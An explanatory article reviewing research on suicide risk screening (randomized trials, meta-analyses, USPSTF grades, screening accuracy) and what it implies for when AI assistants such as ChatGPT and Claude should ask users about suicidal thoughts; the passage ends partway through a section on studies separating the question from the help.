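# Suicide risk screening research and when AI assistants should ask about suicidal thoughts

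## Screening, assessment and a single question: the basic distinctions

Suicide risk screening means asking everyone in a group the same short question, or a few of them, to find the people who are having thoughts of suicide. Hospitals, schools and family doctors do it, and researchers have argued for decades about whether it does any harm and how much good it does. The issue now also arises with general-purpose AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because some of the people who use them to draft letters and fix spreadsheets are in despair. When one of these people sends a message, the assistant can ask about suicide, offer a helpline without asking, or just help with the task. The clinical research is relevant to that choice, but it is easy to misapply because a finding about one kind of enquiry may barely apply to another.

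### Thoughts, plans and attempts

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of ending one's own life. Clinicians call it passive when someone wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and never wake, but has no thought of bringing it about. It is active when the person thinks of killing themselves. Active ideation can occur with or without intent, meaning some intention of acting on the thoughts, and with or without a plan, meaning details that the person has begun to work out. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview from Columbia University, ranks these states in five steps, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan that the person means to carry out. People do not move through these steps in order. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that someone can move towards crisis and back within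 a single conversation.

What counts as suicidal ideation is not fully settled. *Definitions*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes it as "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide", which leaves it unclear whether a passive wish to be dead counts. The Columbia interview begins by asking about that wish. Two studies of suicidal ideation may therefore be counting different people.

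A suicide attempt is something a person does to themselves that could injure them, and that they do with intent to die. It need not cause any injury, and the intent need not be whole-hearted: the version of the CDC definitions that the Indian Health Service reproduces counts any intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate self-harm without that intent, often as a way of getting relief from emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz treat self-injury and suicidal behaviour as distinct, though they often occur in the same people, and earlier self-injury is among the more reliable signs of later risk. Only intent separates an attempt from self-injury, and intent is hard to read from outside. The CDC scheme has a category, undetermined self-directed violence, for cases in which the evidence does not settle the matter. An assistant with nothing but text to go on will often be in the same position.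 (The CDC also discourages some familiar vocabulary. In the list that the Indian Health Service reprints, "suicide" replaces "successful suicide", and "suicidal thoughts and suicidal behavior" replaces "suicidality".)

The most recent US figures come from a government survey of more than 60,000 people. SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and substance use, released the 2025 results in July 2026 (SAMHSA, 2026).

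| In the past year (US, 2025) | Adults 18 and over | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% (13.9 million) | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
| Made a plan | 1.8% (4.9 million) | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% (2.3 million) | 2.9% (738,000) |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | no figure | 11.2% (2.8 million) |

About six adults report serious thoughts for every one who reports an attempt. SAMHSA gives no figure for purely passive ideation, so the number of people with any ideation is presumably higher than the figure in the top row. All three suicide measures fell between 2021 and 2025 among people aged 12 to 25. The figures depend on what people are willing to report. When asked about self-injury, 5.6% of adolescents did not want to say whether they had done it and another 2.9% were unsure. Together, these two groups were three-quarters the size of the group who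 said yes.

### Five acts and one message

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "Can you help me email my manager for another week off? I haven't slept properly since March, and honestly everyone would be better off without me."

The last clause might be just a remark about the office, or it might be a sign of suicidal thoughts. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, the desire for suicide can arise when a person feels both a burden to others and cut off from them. Saltz and Leibowicz list such remarks among the implicit signs of ideation, which are harder to detect than a plain statement. Clinicians and engineers could do at least five different things about a message like this, and people who discuss AI safety often call them all "screening".

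Screening, in the strict sense, means asking everyone the same question regardless of what they have written. An assistant that screened would ask about suicidal thoughts even if the user only wanted a recipe for lentil soup. The advantage is that nobody has to spot a warning sign, but a very large number of people would be asked without having given any reason for it.

In cued asking, the assistant asks in response to a sign. It might write the email and add, "You said everyone would be better off without you. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" Asking this does not take a clinical degree. A programme called QPR, for "Question, Persuade, Refer", trains members of the general public as "gatekeepers" who ask such a question and then steer the person towards help. One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots might be the equivalent of gatekeepers. The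 question in this example is volunteered, meaning that the assistant brings up suicide when the user has not mentioned it. If the user had written "I want to die", a question about it would not be volunteered, because the user would already have raised the subject. Most of the disagreement about what assistants should do concerns volunteered questions, and a universal screen in an assistant would consist almost entirely of them.

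Risk assessment is a long enquiry that begins when a person answers yes to the single question, or shows a sign too clear to need it. An interviewer using the Columbia scale asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can put them aside, and what has kept them from acting. The interviewer then asks about past attempts, including any that the person broke off or somebody else interrupted, and about any preparation. With this user, an assessor would also want to know what happened in March. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the result as a judgment based on many signals, of which past behaviour is the strongest, and most AI systems have no access to a user's past behaviour. They also report that clinicians disagree about whether to assign risk levels at all, since some people labelled "low-risk" soon act on thoughts they never voiced, while others carry a "high-risk"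 label, and its consequences, after the distress has passed. An assistant that can ask the single question well may be quite unfit to carry out the assessment, so somebody else may need to be ready to respond once it has asked.

A statistical model can estimate the probability of a suicide attempt or death over some later period without a conversation, using facts about a person such as age, diagnoses and earlier attempts. The bad sleep and trouble at work in our user's message would add a little to such an estimate, which might be one in 300 for the coming year. Even if that figure is sound, we still wouldn't know whether the user is thinking about suicide tonight. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open how far AI systems should take predictive signals into account.

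Assistants already use the last of the five, silent detection. A small model called a classifier reads the conversation and flags possible suicide risk without asking the user anything. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai, and when it flags a conversation, a banner with helplines appears. The writer of our message would see a draft email with the banner beside it, or only the draft email if the classifier labeled the remark as being about the office.

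A flag can also lead to human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults in which automated monitoring flags a conversation and ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify a person they chose in advance. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to take under an hour, before any notice is sent. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes short notes on earlier safety-relevant exchanges, so that ChatGPT can interpret a harmless-looking request in light of what the user wrote on another day.

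When detection is silent, nobody in the conversation can tell that it has failed. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a product of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no parental alert arrived. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert. An outside tester can't distinguish a classifier that missed the message from an alert that was not yet active, so the test shows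 that the system failed but not at which step.

Two common responses to distress belong to none of the five, because they ask nothing and infer nothing further. The assistant can offer a helpline ("If things get too heavy, you can call or text 988 in the US at any hour") or state concern ("I'm worried by what you wrote about everyone being better off"). Neither burdens the user much if the remark really was about the office, but the assistant learns nothing more unless the user decides to say more. A phone number alone is also limited help. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact that a clinician and patient draw up together. They also note that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay.

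### What a positive result means

Screening questions and classifiers both sort people into positives and negatives, and the same few numbers describe how well they do it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people fill in a short questionnaire, and 50 of them are actually having thoughts of suicide.

| | Thoughts of suicide now | No such thoughts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 40 | 95 | 135 |
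| Negative result | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive results that are correct, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Engineers who build classifiers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". A questionnaire with high sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, and its PPV falls further as the condition gets rarer.

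These numbers have meaning only for a stated target condition, which is what the test is meant to find. Suppose the target for the same 1,000 people is instead an attempt in the following year. At the rate in the SAMHSA survey, about nine of them would make one. If six of those nine were among the 135 who tested positive, sensitivity would be 67% and PPV about 4%, even though the questionnaire answers are the same. If the target is death by suicide, PPV stays very low even in a group that clinicians have already identified as high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

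A claim that a tool "detects suicide risk with 80% sensitivity" omits the most important information, which is the outcome the tool is supposed to detect. This matters for AI assistants because the usual complaint about suicide screening is that it predicts deaths badly. That is true, but an assistant that asks about suicidal thoughts is trying to find out whether someone is having them now. A question can do that well even if it is nearly useless for predicting deaths. A harder problem is establishing who is actually having suicidal thoughts. Short questionnaires are usually checked against a longer interview, so someone who hides the thoughts in both is counted as a correct negative.

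### How many people this concerns

Most discussions start from a figure published in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week around 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million, which at the same rate would mean roughly 1.35 million people.

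It is unclear whether the rate has changed, because OpenAI appears to have published no newer figure. Its May 2026 post on recognising context reports better detection but gives no rate. Its first report on teenage users, as summarised by 凤凰网, covers how long they spend on ChatGPT but not how often they talk about suicide.

The estimate is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. OpenAI warns that it may change materially as the company's definitions and measurements improve, and that small differences in method can change the result a lot because the events are so rare. Its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Anthropic's protocol for Claude flags fiction with heavy themes of suicide and users who want advice on helping somebody else, which is sensible for offering a helpline but would badly inflate a count of people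 at risk. OpenAI's post does not make clear how its estimate treats such conversations. On the other hand, the 0.15% leaves out anyone whose signs were only implicit and anyone who wrote of wishing to be dead but showed no planning or intent.

A larger limit, unrelated to accuracy, is that the 0.15% includes only people who have already said something explicit to the assistant. They may have told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and later died. Responding well to people who speak up is a serious task, but an assistant does not need to ask about suicidal thoughts unprompted to discover them. Asking unprompted is for users like the one who wanted a week off work, who may be having the same thoughts and have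 not said so.

Nobody knows how many users have suicidal thoughts but don't mention them to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's weekly users resembled American adults, about 48 million of them would have had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, while 1.35 million show explicit signs in a week. The size of the silent group can't be found by subtracting one figure from the other, because suicidal thoughts come and go. Far fewer than 48 million people have them in any particular week, and some who don't mention them this week will have done so in another. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and differ from American adults in age. The silent group is likely to be large, but these figures can't show how large. An anonymous survey of users could narrow the estimate, though it would still miss people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts in surveys either.

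## Whether asking about suicide causes harm

If an assistant asks the sleepless user from the last section whether they are thinking of ending their life, the question might give them the idea. Many clinicians have the same worry. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German family doctors in which 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because doing so might encourage suicidal thoughts. In *Practitioners’ perspective*, a study of staff who treat cancer patients, one person rejected this belief on a questionnaire but then told an interviewer, "I am worried that asking about suicidality will give a patient this idea."

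The fear that asking about suicide causes harm has some basis. Suicidal behaviour clusters on psychiatric wards and rises briefly after news coverage of a suicide, so some kinds of exposure to the subject probably do harm. But a question differs from a news story because it doesn't describe a particular person who died, whom someone may identify with and imitate. Harm caused by an enquiry or treatment itself is called an iatrogenic effect. Researchers can test whether asking about suicide has one by asking a randomly chosen half of a group and later comparing the two halves.

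### The randomized trials

The best-known trial, *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005), randomized 2,342 students by class at six high schools in New York State between 2002 and 2004. Half of the students took a mental health survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and the other half took the same survey without those questions. Two days later, all the students answered questions about suicidal thoughts. Of those asked about suicide in the first survey, 4.7% reported having suicidal thoughts since then, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = .49). Distress did not differ significantly between the groups either, at the end of the first survey or two days later. Psychiatric News reported that the two groups averaged 6.5 and 6.6 on a 0-to-90 scale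 of suicidal ideation.

Students who were already struggling did no worse after seeing the suicide questions. Among the 544 with raised depressive symptoms, 18.9% of those who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who had not. Students with a past attempt also appeared less suicidal if they had seen the questions. Gould told Psychiatric News that being asked may have come as a relief. That may be right, but the trial looked at several subgroups, and some can look better by chance. Dazzi and colleagues also overstate the finding. They write that students who answered the suicide questions were less distressed than the controls, but Gould's team found this only among depressed students.

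*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar trial with patients of four general practices in London. All 443 participants had reported low mood or loss of interest, so they were more like the people an assistant might want to ask than a school class is. Researchers telephoned them and asked either six questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour or six about health and lifestyle. The invitation had mentioned only "health and emotional problems", so participants did not know that suicide would come up. Ten to fourteen days later, a different researcher asked everyone about suicide without knowing which questions each person had answered before.

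At the second call, 28.0% of the people who had answered the suicide questions felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% of those who had answered the lifestyle questions. In the same groups, 14.7% and 11.3% had thoughts of taking their own life. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the only person who reported an attempt was in the lifestyle group.

The trial's abstract reports a more reassuring adjusted odds ratio of 0.88. An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common among people who were asked the suicide questions. The raw percentages probably deserve more weight, because the 0.88 comes from a model in which the effect of asking can vary with employment, so it seems to apply only to unemployed participants. The model's estimate for employed participants is worse, but too uncertain to mean much.

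The trial also lost a fifth of its participants before the second call, and its text and tables differ on which group was larger. Based on the tables, 29% of the people asked the suicide questions dropped out, compared with 12% of the others. Based on the text, the figures were 23% and 19%. The larger gap would matter because people upset by the questions might well have avoided the second call.

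Both trials measured people days later, but Harris and Goh's *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?* measured the mood of 259 people just before and just after a survey. One group answered a suicide scale and intensive questions about death, and the other answered a quality-of-life scale. Average mood did not change significantly in either group, or among suicidal participants. Individual moods did change, with 24% ending clearly worse and 20% clearly better. Depressed participants lost some positive feeling in both groups. Both surveys also asked about depression and loneliness, and dwelling on those may have lowered their mood.

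### What the reviews add

Four reviews have since gathered the evidence, and none found that asking does harm on average. Because so few trials exist, the reviews include many of the same ones, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

They also differ in what they count as asking. Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers from 2001 to 2013, none of which reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation. Several of these tested a treatment, such as telephone counselling for suicidal adolescents, or a phone call a month after an attempt. A counsellor's call might well help someone, but that tells us little about a bare question. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. They concluded that their findings support universal screening, which goes too far, since a question can be safe without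 being worth putting to everyone. (Whether screening prevents attempts is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

The review by Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues is the most useful because, of the 17 studies it covered, it pooled only the eight that compared people who had been asked with people who had not. They found that asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, but said a firm conclusion would need more randomized trials with a low risk of bias.

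In the most optimistic review, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) combined 18 studies. They found that suicidal ideation fell slightly after participants encountered suicide-related content (g = −0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation). Suicidal behaviour was also less likely (odds ratio 0.714). People often cite this review as evidence that asking helps.

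The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* breaks down the results by study design, which makes the fall in ideation much less impressive. The fall comes from four samples in which researchers measured the same people before and after exposure. In the seven samples with a comparison group (7,398 participants in total), exposure made no difference to ideation. The finding that adolescents improved about twice as much as adults rests on a single sample of 89 adolescents.

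We should expect suicidal thoughts to decrease after people are asked about them, even if the questions have no effect. These thoughts come and go, and people tend to enter a study or visit a doctor when they are doing badly. Many will have drifted back towards their usual state by the time they are measured again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Crawford's trial shows why a control group is needed. Among the people who were asked the suicide questions at the first call, about 22% said they had thought of taking their life in the past two weeks, and about 15% said so at the second call. In the lifestyle control group, which had not heard the suicide questions before, the figure at the second call was 11%, so the drop in the first group is not evidence that being asked helped.

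The same problem affects *What's the harm in asking about suicidal ideation?* by Mathias, Furr and colleagues. Every six months for up to two years, they questioned adolescents who had been psychiatric inpatients, and those with the worst suicidal thoughts at the start improved the most. Dazzi and colleagues suggest, partly on this evidence, that repeated questions may benefit people. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because people with extreme scores on one measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next.

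It can't explain the result for suicidal behaviour, which comes from comparisons between groups. That result is hard to apply to questions alone because the review's "suicide-related content" also includes information and discussion. Dazzi and colleagues describe one study of this kind, which tested a suicide education programme in high schools and found fewer self-reported attempts three months later. If programmes like that account for much of the pooled effect, the 0.714 is weak evidence about the effect of asking a single question.

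### How large a harm the trials can rule out

A trial may find no significant harm because there is none, or because it had too few people to detect it. To show that asking is safe, researchers must decide in advance how much harm would be too much and show that the data exclude a harm of that size. A trial designed to do this is called a non-inferiority trial. O'Halloran (2013), in *Is this a non-inferiority trial?*, argued that Crawford's trial should meet this standard and probably didn't. Crawford's team had recruited enough people to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who felt that life was not worth living. They could easily have missed a smaller rise, and O'Halloran suspected that even a rise of half was still possible.

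The published counts support O'Halloran. People who were asked the suicide questions were 1.17 times as likely as the others to feel that life was not worth living. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 0.82 to 1.66. A 50% increase, or a ratio of 1.5, is well within that range.

The table applies the same reasoning to other outcomes. Its last column shows the rate in the group that wasn't asked about suicide, increased by the largest effect within the 95% confidence interval.

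| Trial and outcome | Without suicide questions | With suicide questions | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould: suicidal thoughts over two days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Crawford: life not worth living | 24.1% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Crawford: wished to be dead | 22.9% | 23.2% | 33% |
| Crawford: thought of taking their life | 11.3% | 14.7% | 24% |

The last column gives worst cases, and the true effects are probably much closer to the values in the column before it. People asked about suicide did slightly worse in every row, but three of the four rows describe the same Londoners, so the rows are not independent evidence. When studies are pooled, a comparison of more than 7,000 people can in principle detect an average shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the pooled comparisons found none. A large average rise in suicidal thoughts is therefore very unlikely.

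None of these trials would have detected a serious harm to one person in a thousand. If asking about suicide caused harm at that rate, an assistant that asked a million people would seriously hurt a thousand of them. The trials would not have detected a benefit of the same size either.

Individual trials are too small to rule out even large increases in suicide attempts. None of the 164 people in Crawford's trial who received the suicide questions and stayed in the study reported an attempt, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, six times the 0.3% that the researchers expected over two weeks. They estimated that a trial of self-harm would need more than a million participants. That estimate must assume a very small effect, but even a trial designed only to detect a 50% increase would need about 52,000, roughly four times as many people as in all the studies that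 Blades and colleagues combined. The belief that asking does not cause attempts rests mostly on the findings about suicidal thoughts, the pooled odds ratio of 0.714, and the lack of any obvious sign of harm.

### Repeated questions and the people who feel worse

A user may talk to an assistant every day, so we need to know the effect of repeated questions as well as that of a single survey. Psychologists now often study suicidal thoughts by sending questions to people's phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment.

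In *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?*, Law, Furr and colleagues randomly assigned 282 adults to two groups. Many had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and a high rate of self-harm. For two weeks, one group answered repeated questions that included suicide, and the other answered questions about bad experiences that did not. The researchers found little evidence of harm, even among people with the disorder. A handful of effects reached or came close to statistical significance, as usually happens when a study makes many comparisons.

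A six-week study of 101 adults with recent active suicidal thoughts gave participants up to 18 short surveys on some days and up to six on others. Their suicidal thoughts did not become more severe over an hour of repeated questions, and were no worse on days with more surveys. People whose thoughts were worsening were also less likely to stop answering, so the lack of observed harm doesn't seem to be due to missing answers. But the study asked everyone about suicide every day, so it can't show how they would have fared without being asked.

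The same limit applies to a study of 192 children aged 8 to 12 by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), described in the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*. Children with no history of suicidal thoughts answered screening questions monthly for a year, and those with a history answered weekly. Positive answers did not become significantly more common in either group, and a Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect.

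A null result can still leave open the possibility of a large increase, as the results for the lower-risk children show. Their odds of a positive answer rose by an estimated 4% from one survey period to the next, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. If each period is a month, the upper end would mean that the odds more than doubled over the year, from a very low starting point. Only 1.6% of this group's answers were positive, perhaps ten in all, so the estimate is too uncertain to count as a sign of harm.

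Averages can also hide people who react badly. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, questioned 82 people with suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. Average mood and suicidal ideation stayed stable. Yet among those who gave feedback afterwards, ten people (18%) said the questions had triggered suicidal thoughts, and six (10%) said the questions had made their suicidal thoughts worse. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or more borderline traits were more likely to say the questions had triggered suicidal thoughts. Those who said their thoughts had worsened tended to have started with more severe depression, anxiety and suicidal ideation, and more borderline traits.

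However, the ratings these same people had entered on their phones showed no rise. They may have misremembered, or the effect may have been too brief to show up in a linear trend over weeks of ratings. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) points to the second explanation. It reports interviews with 16 people who had left psychiatric hospital after a suicidal crisis or attempt and had then answered surveys for up to six months. Some said a survey had intensified their suicidal thoughts or started them when they had been thinking of something else. "Not often, but it definitely did happen," one said. The thoughts lasted a few hours, and nobody linked the surveys to a suicidal act.

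Other participants in the same study found the questions steadying, or felt less alone because somebody had written them. Older studies also found mixed reactions. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, in which suicidal feelings rose during 16% of assessment sessions and fell during 18%. The average change was close to zero, but 77% of the women had at least one session in which the feelings rose. In another set of studies, researchers interviewed 63 people at length about their self-harm or suicidal feelings. At the end, 57% felt better and 22% felt worse, mostly because the interview had reminded them of their difficulties.

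So asking about suicide is harmless on average, but it does harm some people. For most of them, the harm seems to be feeling worse for a few hours, which matters but is much less serious than what the doctors in the German survey feared.

### What carries over to an assistant

Teenagers, London patients and people with severe illness have answered plain questions about suicide on paper, by telephone or on a phone screen, and their suicidal thoughts have not risen much on average. The same is probably true when an AI assistant asks the questions in a chat window. But the setting is different, and researchers have tested only some of the differences.

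| | In the studies | With an assistant | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | People had agreed to take part in research | The user wanted help with an email | No |
| Expectation | Phone-survey participants knew the topic; Crawford's did not | The question comes as a surprise | Partly |
| A person on call | From staff who respond within minutes to a list of phone numbers | Often only a helpline number | Partly |
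| Number of occasions | From one survey to 18 in a day | Any number, over months or years | Yes, among volunteers |
| Reason for asking | The study's schedule | Something the user wrote | No |
| Reply to the answer | None, or one from a trained person | Whatever the assistant writes next | Barely |

The person on call matters because many of the studies tested asking about suicide together with responding to the answer. When someone in Crawford's trial said life was not worth living, the researcher asked more about their risk and told them where to find help. If the person had a plan, the researcher also asked permission to contact their clinic.

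In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked 83 young outpatients in China about suicidal thoughts. Investigators tried to reach participants within 15 minutes of a high-risk answer, and called their parents if they got no reply. Suicidal thoughts decreased during the study, but the decrease can't be attributed to the questions because there was no control group and participants received so much attention from staff. Psychiatrists had also excluded anyone who needed immediate intensive care, and no AI assistant can screen its users this way.

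The studies by Kivelä and Spangenberg are closer to an assistant's situation because nobody read the answers as they came in. Average suicidal ideation still did not rise in Kivelä's study. But Kivelä's team had written a safety plan with every participant beforehand and informed their doctors, and Spangenberg's team had given participants a card with emergency numbers. None of these studies randomly assigned people to have a human on call or not, so we don't know how much of the apparent safety comes from the available human support.

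The reason for asking may matter more. In the trials, everyone in a group got the same questions, so nobody could take them as a comment on themselves. An assistant that asks because the user wrote "everyone would be better off without me" also shows the user how it interpreted the remark. Some people will be glad that it noticed, but others may feel accused or watched, or decide to be more careful about what they type. Two of Chen's participants felt monitored even though they had signed up for a monitoring study. The screening trials can't establish how people react to being asked because of something they wrote.

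They also can't show what happens after someone says yes. The closest evidence is a randomized trial of automated online feedback on people's symptoms (Sikorski and colleagues, 2025), which could not rule out that untailored feedback increases the risk of suicidal thoughts getting worse. An assistant that gives the same block of text to everyone who says yes would run that risk, even if it asked the question carefully.

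## Whether asking lowers the risk of suicide

Asking people about suicidal thoughts rarely does harm, but it may not lower their risk of suicide either. Asking doesn't treat the thoughts, so it can prevent an attempt only if the person says yes, whoever asked responds well, the person reaches some kind of help, and the help works. The question might also bring some relief, as Gould suspected, but the controlled trials found no such benefit on average. When clinicians say that screening works, they usually mean the whole sequence from question to help. It is easy to credit or blame the question for the results of the help.

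### What the US Preventive Services Task Force decided

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of experts that grades the evidence for screening tests, and its grades influence what American doctors offer and what insurers pay for. In 2014 it found the evidence on suicide screening insufficient for adolescents and adults. It reached the same conclusion in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) and *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). This grade, called an I statement, means the panel can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and it is separate from the grade for tests the panel advises against. In March 2026 the journal American Family Physician published a clinical summary, *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), with the same grade, and no newer statement appears to have replaced it.

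The panel had very little evidence. In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (2022) found no trial in young people that compared screening with no screening and measured benefits. In *Depression and Suicide Risk Screening*, O'Connor, Perdue and colleagues found only one such trial in adults, Crawford's London trial, which was too small and too short to show whether screening prevents suicide attempts.

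The lack of direct trials doesn't fully explain the grade, though. Viswanathan's team found no such trials of depression screening in adolescents either, yet the panel recommends that doctors screen for depression from the age of 12. It based that recommendation on indirect evidence that questionnaires identify depression reasonably well and that treatment helps. The indirect evidence for suicide risk screening was too weak. Only one study of accuracy in adolescents qualified, and the treatment trials showed little evidence of benefit. Viswanathan and colleagues pooled five trials in young people and found a relative risk of self-harm of 0.88 with the treatments being tested (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.24). O'Connor and colleagues pooled 12 adult trials and found an odds ratio of 0.94 for a suicide attempt (0.73 to 1.22).

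These results are less discouraging than they look, because most of the control groups were getting therapy, medication or support too. Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal people without care, so the trials mainly compare one kind of help with another. The value of screening depends on whether people who get help do better than people whose suicide risk nobody has noticed, and the treatment trials include almost none of the latter.

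The I statements also apply only to people with no diagnosed mental disorder who show no recognised signs of depression or suicide risk. For everyone else, the 2026 summary tells doctors to know the signs, listen to patients' concerns and make sure that people who need help get it. The grade is therefore relevant to whether an assistant should ask every user about suicide, but it has little bearing on whether to ask the sleepless user who wrote that everyone would be better off without them.

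Even with this grade, doctors who follow the panel's advice on depression will often ask about suicide. Many doctors use the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire whose last item is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

### The claim that screening may raise attempts

O'Connor's review doesn't show that screening increases suicide attempts, though this more alarming reading has circulated among doctors. Smith (2023), in *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?*, summarised the review for the website JournalFeed and wrote that suicide screening, with various interventions, "may actually increase attempts". The increase comes from one trial of treatments, which enrolled 18,882 adults in US health systems because of their answers to the PHQ-9 item on suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care, a care management programme or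 a low-intensity online programme that taught coping skills. Everyone in the trial had already answered the question, so the question can't explain a difference between the groups.

Care management made no detectable difference to suicide attempts (hazard ratio 1.07). People in the online group were more likely to attempt suicide than people in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). About 3% of the usual-care group made an attempt over 18 months, so the increase would be roughly one extra person in a hundred. The 12 trials behind the odds ratio of 0.94 are treatment trials, though Smith also calls them "suicide screening studies". O'Connor's team left the online programme out of that calculation.

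The finding still matters for AI assistants because a light online programme for people who have just admitted to suicidal thoughts is closer to what an assistant could offer than anything a clinic does in person. One trial whose interval nearly reaches 1 doesn't establish that such programmes are dangerous, but it is a reason to doubt that supportive material on a screen is harmless.

### The case for screening without waiting for trials

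Hospital and paediatric bodies have gone further than the Task Force. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends screening medical patients for suicide risk, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advises it for everyone aged 12 and over. Supporters point first to missed opportunities, since 45% of Americans who die by suicide see a primary care provider in the month before, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Integrating suicide prevention approaches into primary care* (2026). Because the questions are short and the trials have found no large harm, supporters see little reason to wait for a perfect experiment before asking. They also point out that a lack of trials is not evidence that screening has no benefit.

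The Task Force's I statement means roughly that there is too little evidence to judge whether screening works, so it doesn't justify concluding that screening fails. Hospitals have since added evidence, but it often answers a different question. *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department* covers 17,332 patients aged 10 to 18. Staff completed the screening in 84.8% of visits. Among patients who returned within six months, those rated high-risk by the screen were 15.5 times as likely to have made an attempt as those rated minimal-risk. This is good evidence that a busy department can screen patients and that their answers help identify who is at higher risk. Screening still misses many patients, however. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* reports that only 181 of 495 patients who later attempted suicide had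 screened positive for moderate or high risk. And because the first study had no unscreened group for comparison, it can't show whether asking helped any of the children.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs recommends the PHQ-9 for its patients, and O'Connor's team mentions the department as a system that screens without reports of harm. The department's REACH VET programme has more evidence of benefit. It uses a statistical model to identify high-risk patients from their records, and clinicians then contact them. Evaluations have linked the programme to more safety planning and fewer non-fatal suicide attempts. It doesn't use a screening question to find patients, so any benefit would come from the contact and care that follow.

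### Studies that separate the question from the help

Four studies come closer to showing what screening adds. SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe) was a randomized trial in schools in ten European countries and Israel. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of ED-SAFE, which took place in eight American emergency departments. Its successor, ED-SAFE 2, was an attempt to make the same kind of care routine. The newest study, *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (Richards, Cruz and colleagues, 2024), appeared after the Task Force's reviews.

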